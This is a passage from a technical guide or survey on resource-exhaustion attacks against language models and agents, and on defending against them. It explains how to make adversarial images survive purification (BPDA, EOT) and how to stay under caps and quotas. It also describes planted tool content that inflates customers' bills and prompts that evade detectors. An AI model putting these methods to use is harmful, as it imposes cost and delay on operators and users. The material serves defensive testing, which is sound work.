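where ε is the largest permitted change and L is lower when the model is less likely to end its answer. The attack software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect L after cleaning, adjusts the pixels and repeats the process. It keeps changes that survive cleaning and discards those that don't.

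In the resizing example, the attacker can raise all four neighboring pixels by 8 so that the changes no longer cancel. An attack can also survive JPEG compression. If all the changes in a block match one of its 64 patterns, changing each pixel by up to 8 can alter that pattern's strength by more than 50, which is too much for rounding with a step of 40 to remove.

Rounding creates a technical obstacle because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded result. The attack software then can't tell which direction to move the pixel. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) solves this by using the real cleaning step to produce the image and a smooth substitute to calculate the next adjustment. For random noise or resizing, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the calculation over many random versions:

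(1/K) Σ L(T_k(x + δ)),

where T_k is one of K random versions. The attacker then finds changes that work for most of them. Keeping the random choice secret therefore gives limited protection.

These methods increase the computation an attack needs. If averaging over ten versions made every step take ten times as long, a verbose image that took seven minutes to create would take about 70. A diffusion purifier adds even more computation, because the attacker has to account for many rounds of noise removal. But the attacker can reuse the finished image, so the extra computation may not matter.

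An attacker without access to the model's weights may not need to know the cleaning method. The attacker can submit altered images, measure the length of each answer and keep the changes that lengthen the answers most. Every submitted image passes through the cleaning step, so this search favors changes that survive it. The search needs many queries, so the operator may be able to stop it with account quotas.

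### Delay and lost detail

Cleaning affects every image, including the vast majority that contain no attack. JPEG compression and resizing take little computation, but diffusion purification runs a large model, often several times. If a service receives 100,000 images a day and purification takes one second of chip time per image, it adds about 28 hours of chip time a day, which costs about $83 at $3 an hour.

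If 1,000 of those images are attacks and the output cap is 1,024 tokens, the attacks cost only about $20 a day at Claude Opus 5.5's list price. Cleaning would cost four times as much as the output it prevented, even if it stopped every attack. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, the attacks could cost about $655 a day, and cleaning would be worth considering. The operator should set a suitable output cap before paying for cleaning.

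Loss of detail can be a more serious problem. A letter-size page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,550 pixels wide, and lowercase letters in 10-point type are roughly 20 pixels tall. If the server shrinks the page to 336 pixels wide, the letters will be less than 3 pixels tall and unreadable. Strong JPEG compression can blur small print and the thin lines in a chart.

Diffusion purification can introduce errors that are harder to notice than blur, because the diffusion model fills in missing detail with something plausible. It could turn a 3 on an invoice into a sharp 8, or remove a small abnormality from a medical scan. Medical services should keep the original image and rely on output limits unless tests on their own scans show that cleaning is safe.

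An operator can avoid most of these drawbacks by cleaning an image only when the model's answer becomes unusually long. In the example above, if the server waits until an answer passes the 99th percentile of legitimate length, it will clean about 990 ordinary images and up to 1,000 attacks. That takes about 33 minutes of chip time a day instead of 28 hours.

If an answer runs long, the server would pause it and generate another from a cleaned copy of the image. If the new answer is short, the original image may contain an attack, although cleaning could also have removed text that the model needed. If the new answer is also long, the server can continue the original one up to its normal length cap. This limits the harm that cleaning does to documents and scans, but it delays legitimate long answers. It also won't identify an attack designed to keep working after cleaning.

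### When the image itself asks for long output

Cleaning can't remove a request that people can read in the image. An attacker can photograph a page that says "write a 50,000-word history of this town" or upload a long scanned document for transcription. A good purifier preserves the text in both, because legitimate users need the model to read text in their images.

The server can use text-recognition software to extract words from an image and apply the same filters it uses on typed prompts. The filters can then catch nonsense text there, but fluent requests remain hard to identify. If an attacker planted the image, the server can compare its words with what the user typed. A user who asked for a one-sentence caption probably didn't want a 50,000-word history, so the server can keep its low cap on output length. If the user typed "follow the instructions in this image", the two requests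 don't conflict, and the server has to treat the image like any other request for long output.

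## Testing against attackers who stay below the thresholds

Caps, quotas and detectors all have thresholds, and an attacker who knows them can stay just below each one. The most output such an attacker can obtain is the product of three numbers: the tokens each request can produce without triggering anything, the requests each account may send, and the number of accounts. A token quota may stop an account sooner, so the daily limit is

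E = A × min(R × L, Q),

where A is the number of accounts, R the requests each may send in a day, L the lowest threshold on the length of an answer and Q the daily token quota of one account.

Suppose a normal answer has 400 tokens and the lowest threshold is 2,000. Each attack request can use up to five times the normal amount. A daily quota of 100,000 tokens per account allows 50 such requests, so 1,000 accounts can generate 100 million tokens a day. If a million tokens costs the operator $10, the attack costs the operator $1,000 a day. The attack also generates 2.5 times as many tokens as the legitimate traffic of the service described earlier, which handles 100,000 requests a day averaging 400 tokens, or 40 million tokens in total.

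### What lowers the bound

The table changes one setting at a time from this example:

| Change | Undetected output per day (tokens) | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $1,000 |
| Threshold of 1,000 tokens per answer | 100 million | $1,000 |
| Threshold of 1,000 tokens and 50 requests per account | 50 million | $500 |
| Quota of 20,000 tokens per account | 20 million | $200 |
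| Attacker limited to 100 accounts | 10 million | $100 |

Halving the threshold alone doesn't change the total output, because the attacker can send 100 shorter requests instead of 50. It does reduce the load on the server, since with 100-token prompts the shorter answers need about 45 percent fewer cached reads. A quota of 20,000 tokens cuts the total output by 80 percent, but it would also stop the 21,600-token transcription discussed earlier.

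A token bucket designed to smooth out bursts can permit far more than a daily quota. An account with the bucket described earlier, which holds 10,000 tokens and refills at 100 a second, can use 8.65 million tokens in a day. For 1,000 accounts, that comes to $86,500 a day, if the servers could generate the text fast enough. In the GateDrain paper, Gu and colleagues extend the earlier limit for one account, B + RW over W seconds, to n accounts and to a single bucket that all unverified accounts share. The two limits are

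n(B + RW) and b + rW,

where b and r are the size and refill rate of the shared bucket. Only the limit for the shared bucket doesn't depend on the number of accounts.

An attacker can use the room that an operator leaves for ordinary variation in traffic. Gu and colleagues set each account's refill rate at 1.5 times the average legitimate rate and the shared rate at 1.3 times the expected total. In the earlier tests of attackers who adjusted their traffic to these limits, attack requests made up as much as 59 percent of the cloud model's work, compared with 68 percent in the main test without a defense.

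An operator should assume that attackers can come very close to a threshold, since a caller can often set a maximum answer length. Automated attacks seem less exact. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a program to write prompts aimed at a chosen output length. The outputs averaged 2.7 times the model's context window, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The training reward stopped rising at the target but didn't penalize longer output, so it didn't train the program to keep outputs just below a limit.

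### Who pays for undetected output

If 1,000 accounts use their full quota every day for 30 days, they obtain 3 billion tokens, which cost the operator $30,000 to generate. The result depends on how the service charges:

| Service | What the attacker pays | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The cost of opening 1,000 accounts | Loses $30,000 |
| Subscription at $20 a month | $20,000 | Loses $10,000 |
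| Pay-per-token at $20 per million | $60,000 | Earns $30,000 |
| Pay-per-token, with planted content | Nothing per request | Earns $30,000, while customers pay $60,000 |

The subscription service loses only $10 per account because it has a token quota, but many subscriptions limit messages instead. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for such plans, which charge a fixed fee and let an attacker hold several subscriptions at once. Its prompts produced responses averaging 18,759 tokens across ten models. At that length, one account on a plan that allows 100 messages a day could use about 56 million tokens a month, which would cost the operator about $560.

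Planted content shifts the loss to customers, and the loss can exceed the price of one long answer because agents often keep what they read. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied an attacker who controls the results of a tool that a customer's agent already uses. The agent sends earlier results back to the model with every new call, so the customer pays for them repeatedly. If the first prompt has P tokens and each result adds T, then N calls process

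NP + TN(N − 1)/2

input tokens. Of 69 attack sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than 10 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine legitimate sessions cost 2.5 cents. Most of the attacks inflated the input. Three that asked for long output instead cost up to 81 cents.

Fewer attackers could control an agent's tool than could plant a document for the agent to fetch. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes tool control as a much stronger capability than inserting text into content the agent fetches.

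### Why attackers can adapt to a detector but not to a cap

The advantage of caps described earlier, that no adjustment to an input can get past them, matters most when a detector is the main protection. If a detector catches a share d of attacks after s tokens and the rest run to a cap of C, the average output per attack is

(1 − d)C + ds.

With a cap of 32,768 tokens, a detector that catches 95 percent of attacks after 500 tokens reduces the average output per attack to about 2,100 tokens. That is better than a cap of 4,096 tokens with no detector. If attackers adapt until the detector catches only 1.6 percent of attacks, the average rises to about 32,250 tokens, while the lower cap still limits every attack to 4,096.

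Research on jailbreaks suggests that detection can drop sharply when attackers adapt. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded on 94 to 98 percent of harmful requests across two models, and a detector with a fixed threshold flagged none of them.

Making a detector stricter doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *OTora* (2026) tested a filter that discards content that seems irrelevant to an online shopping agent's task. The attack used text planted in the content the agent reads:

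| Filter threshold | Successful attacks | Increase in reasoning | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 9.7× | 95% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 8.9× | 89% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 7.8× | 81% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 6.3× | 64% |

At the strictest setting, nearly half the attacks still succeeded, and accuracy on ordinary tasks had fallen by 31 percentage points.

Caps also involve a trade-off, though the operator can calculate it in advance. *OTora* also tested a rule that stops the agent when one turn uses more reasoning tokens than the legitimate average plus c standard deviations. If lengths are exponentially distributed, the standard deviation equals the mean, so this rule lets an attacker use up to 1 + c times the mean length and stops a share e^−(1 + c) of legitimate turns. Lowering c from 4 to 2 reduces the attacker's limit from five times the mean to three, but raises the share of legitimate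 turns stopped from about 0.7 percent to about 5 percent. *OTora* concludes that no fixed threshold fully suppresses the attack without harming ordinary tasks.

A limit can cut off long legitimate answers, and an attacker can also use it to do harm. If planted content pushes a customer's agent to its spending limit, the limit stops the agent before it finishes the customer's task. A test that measures only the money saved would count this as a success.

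### What ReasoningBomb's evasion rates measure

In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, ReasoningBomb evaded detection 98.4 to 99.8 percent of the time. The input check combined a perplexity filter with GPT-4o, which judged whether the prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning. For the output check, GPT-4o judged the first 2,000 tokens. The combined defense blocked a request if either check flagged it.

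The table compares ReasoningBomb with ordinary questions and other attacks:

| Requests | Average output (tokens) | Flagged on input | Flagged on output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Puzzles from an untrained model, reasoning off | 14,470 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
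| Puzzles from an untrained model, reasoning on | 12,369 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Liu and colleagues wanted the attack to be hard to detect, but they didn't train it against a detector. The training rewarded prompts for variety and for the amount of reasoning they were likely to cause, and kept the wording close to ordinary language. The untrained model's puzzles evaded detection almost as often as the trained model's, so training can't explain most of the evasion. The detectors failed because a difficult, well-written puzzle resembles a legitimate question.

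These rates therefore show how the detectors performed against an attack that wasn't tailored to them. The rates match 1, 6 and 7 flags in 450 runs (150 prompts with three runs each). An attacker who tailored prompts to these detectors could probably do at least as well, though there were few detections left to avoid. A current model might be a better judge than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

Better judgment may not be enough, because legitimate problems can need nearly as much reasoning. On this model, ReasoningBomb produced only about 1.6 times as much output as the competition mathematics problems did. A length threshold that stopped most of the attacks would also stop many legitimate solutions. The absence of false alarms on input is also weak evidence, because the legitimate requests were 100 factual questions and 30 mathematics problems, with no long translations or reports.

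Liu and colleagues also measured how much of a server's time the attack could take under different output caps. One request in ten was an attack:

| Output cap (tokens) | Share of computing time used by attacks | Time per attack, relative to an ordinary request | Fall in ordinary requests completed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 27% | 3.4× | 29% |
| 8K | 43% | 6.8× | 34% |
| 16K | 57% | 12× | 45% |
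| 32K | 64% | 16× | 50% |

The third column follows from the second. Lowering the cap from 32K to 4K cut the ratio of attack time to ordinary request time by about 80 percent, but each attack still took more than three times as long as a factual question. The last column overstates the harm to other users. The simulated server handled one request at a time, and attacks replaced a tenth of the ordinary requests, so the rate would have fallen by 10 percent even if attacks had taken no longer than ordinary requests.

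### Tests in which the attacker knows the defense

Few researchers have tested defenses against attackers who know how those defenses work. Gu and colleagues write in the defense summary of their September 2026 survey that no defense had been tested against an adaptive latency attack, but earlier in the same chapter they report that adaptive attacks defeated twelve image-preprocessing methods. That result comes from GateDrain, which also contains the tests of attackers who adjusted their traffic to stay within the account limits.

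Zhang and colleagues ran a related test in *Persistent Billable State*. Their defense combines four limits, which the agent's software checks before each call to the model:

- the size of the prompt, for one call and for the whole session
- the growth of the prompt from one call to the next
- the number of tool calls
- the total cost, with a limit of 10 cents in the middle of three settings

The growth limit caught most of the recorded attacks that were caught early. It triggers when the prompt grows between calls by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore constructed sequences of calls that stayed below this limit. One increased the prompt by 9,999 tokens each time. The limit on prompt size stopped it at the third call, when it had cost 10.3 cents. None of the seven test sequences, including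 one that was designed to trigger the growth limit, cost more than 10.5 cents.

The attacker in these tests could avoid the growth limit but not the limits on totals. The sequences were calculated and replayed offline, so no attacker searched for a better strategy against a running system.

The result also depends on how much one call can cost. The software compares the total with the limit only between calls, so a session can exceed 10 cents by the price of its last call. The excess was at most half a cent in this test, but with Claude Opus 5.5 and no output cap below the provider's ceiling, one answer could add $2.56. A spending limit on a session therefore needs an output cap on each call.

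An attacker who stays below all four limits can still add almost 10 cents in charges per session, about four times the cost of the most expensive legitimate session. If planted content reaches 1,000 sessions a day, it can cost customers nearly $100 a day without triggering any of the limits.

### When separate limits do not limit the total

If an agent is limited to 4,096 output tokens per step and 15 steps per task, an attack can make it generate 61,440 tokens without exceeding either limit. Those tokens cost $1.23 at Claude Opus 5.5's list price. If each step's output stays in the context and the first prompt has 1,000 tokens, the agent also processes about 445,000 input tokens, which cost another $1.78 before any discount for cached text. The total is about $3, or 35 times the cost of a single answer that reaches the 4,096-token cap.

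The total grows again if the agent can start other agents. If it starts three, each with its own limit of 15 steps, the four together can spend about $12. A judge that screens prompts, a model that rewrites them and automatic retries also add costs, and each may have a separate limit.

Limits can also move the damage to another part of the system. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on systems that pass data through several models. Batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds didn't neutralize the attack. Either throughput collapsed or the system discarded 96.7 percent of its data.

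To limit a whole task, the operator needs one budget shared by all its calls. The software can apply the reservation method described earlier to each call, counting input as well as output. A new agent takes its allowance from the budget of the task that started it. The budget also has to cover retries and continuations, or an attacker can exceed it by making calls fail. Each account also needs a limit on its total use across tasks, and unverified accounts need a combined limit as a group.

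Budgets for whole tasks can interrupt long legitimate work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a limit of five consecutive tool steps stopped all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. A step limit tied to how fast the stored text was growing stopped none of the 60, and the full defense still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The 10-cent spending limit stopped seven of the legitimate tasks.

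Another version of the spending limit rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the software verified that a task was making progress. Under this version, 22 of 24 tasks succeeded, compared with 13 tasks under a fixed limit of 10 cents. Zhang and colleagues warn that the higher budget alone could explain the improvement. All nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted had already reached nine of their ten milestones, so a slightly higher fixed limit might have worked as well.

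### How soon totals catch a slow attack

Limits on total tokens usually stop attacks later than rules that detect sudden growth. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a growth rule stopped attacks after an average of 2.3 turns, when they had incurred about 5 percent of their full cost. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped them after an average of 4.7 turns, at 26 percent of their full cost. Neither stopped any of 1,050 legitimate test runs. An attacker can avoid the growth rule by adding text slowly, but if the text keeps accumulating, it eventually reaches the ceiling.

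The same applies over days. If an account has a monthly quota of M tokens and uses u tokens a day, it reaches the quota after M/u days. With a monthly quota of 600,000 tokens, an account that uses 100,000 a day has to stop after six days, one that uses 40,000 has to stop after 15, and one that uses 20,000 lasts the whole month. However quickly they use their quotas, 1,000 accounts can run up at most $6,000 a month in costs, compared with $30,000 under the daily quota alone.

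A monitor can react sooner by comparing an account with its own history. Suppose daily use varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ, and an attacker who has taken over or prepared the account adds δ tokens a day. After n days, the extra use is nδ, while the random variation in the total is about σ√n. If the monitor raises an alert at z standard deviations, the attack reaches that level after about

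n = (zσ/δ)² days.

With σ = 4,000 and z = 3, the results are:

| Extra tokens per day | Days until alert | Extra tokens by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9 | 36,000 |
| 2,000 | 36 | 72,000 |
| 1,000 | 144 | 144,000 |

Halving the daily amount makes the attack last four times as long and doubles the total. Even so, 1,000 accounts that each add 1,000 tokens a day cost the operator $10 a day, compared with $1,000 when they use their full quotas.

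This calculation assumes that the account's normal use is known and that one day's use doesn't affect the next. A new account has no history, so its use has to be compared with other users'. That comparison helps less, because adding up many days averages out daily variation but not lasting differences between people. Even after a year, an attacker who uses 20,000 tokens a day looks the same as a translator who uses the same number. False alarms also accumulate. At any one check, about 135 in 100,000 legitimate accounts would exceed a threshold of three standard deviations. An alert should therefore lead to a review or a smaller allowance before a suspension.

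Totals for the whole service can reveal an attack spread over many accounts. If legitimate output averages 40 million tokens a day with a standard deviation of 2 million, an attack that adds 100 million is obvious on the first day. To stay below an alert set at three standard deviations, the attacker must add less than about 6 million tokens a day, which costs $60. A smaller attack can still show up in the cumulative total over a longer period. An extra million tokens a day would push that total three standard deviations above its expected value after about 36 days.

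The service's total doesn't identify the accounts responsible, but the lengths of their answers may help. If legitimate lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 400 tokens, only about 190 of 100,000 answers will have between 1,900 and 2,000 tokens. The attack in the opening example would add 50,000 answers in that range. Attackers can vary the lengths to hide this peak, but they have to send more requests to use the same quota. If the operator can't separate the accounts and limits the whole group, legitimate users lose service too, as the GateDrain tests showed.

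### A test protocol

A useful test compares defenses when they harm the same share of legitimate requests. The operator first decides how large that share may be, for example 0.5 percent. A request should count as harmed if the defense rejects it, cuts off or shortens the answer, or delays the answer beyond a stated time. The limit should apply separately to each kind of task, because a defense could cut off every long translation and still harm less than 0.5 percent of all requests. The operator then sets each defense as strictly as the limit allows.

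The operator should choose the thresholds on one sample of legitimate traffic and measure the harm on another. Gu and colleagues followed a similar rule in GateDrain, where no attack data influenced the settings. The second sample has to be large enough to reveal rare false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found none in 210 runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 requests without a false alarm. The sample should include long reports, transcriptions, difficult proofs and answers with legitimate repetition.

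Once the settings are final, the test attacker receives a full description of the defense, including every threshold and reset time. The report should state how many queries, accounts and dollars the attacker may use. The attacker then tries several strategies, such as staying just below each limit, dividing traffic among accounts, sending bursts after a reset and spreading the attack over weeks. The main result is the highest cost that any strategy imposes on the service, because a real attacker will choose the most damaging one.

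Researchers can test caps, quotas and schedulers without attack prompts by having a test server ignore the end token and generate harmless text of whatever length the attacker's strategy requires. Tests of detectors need realistic inputs, so researchers should run them on isolated servers with their own accounts.

Miao and colleagues found that no defense they tested fully removed the effect of Chatter Attack, so a pass-or-fail result would not be very informative. The report should instead give the number of tokens the attack still uses per day, and their dollar cost, for several numbers of accounts. It should also give the normal output length, the output cap and what the attack cost the attacker. In their survey, Gu and colleagues recommend including a hardware-independent measure of work. For text generation, this can be the number of decoding steps.

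They also recommend measuring the effect on the whole system. If generation takes a share f of the normal response time and an attack makes it A times as long, the whole response takes

1 + f(A − 1)

times as long, provided that the stages run one after another. When generation takes 80 percent of the time, a fivefold increase makes the response 4.2 times slower. If users give up once a response takes three times as long as normal, the operator has to keep A below 3.5. This formula describes the delay for someone who submits planted content.

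Testers need a load test to measure how much an attack delays other users. The test server should use continuous batching and run close to its normal peak load, since attacks do little harm when memory is plentiful. Testers should report the median and 99th percentile of time to first token for legitimate users, the share of their requests that the server rejected, and the number it completed per minute. Delay alone can be misleading, because a service can keep it low by rejecting many requests, as the shared limit in GateDrain did. Testers should keep measuring after the attack stops, until the queue and memory use return to normal, because a backlog can delay users long after the last attack request.
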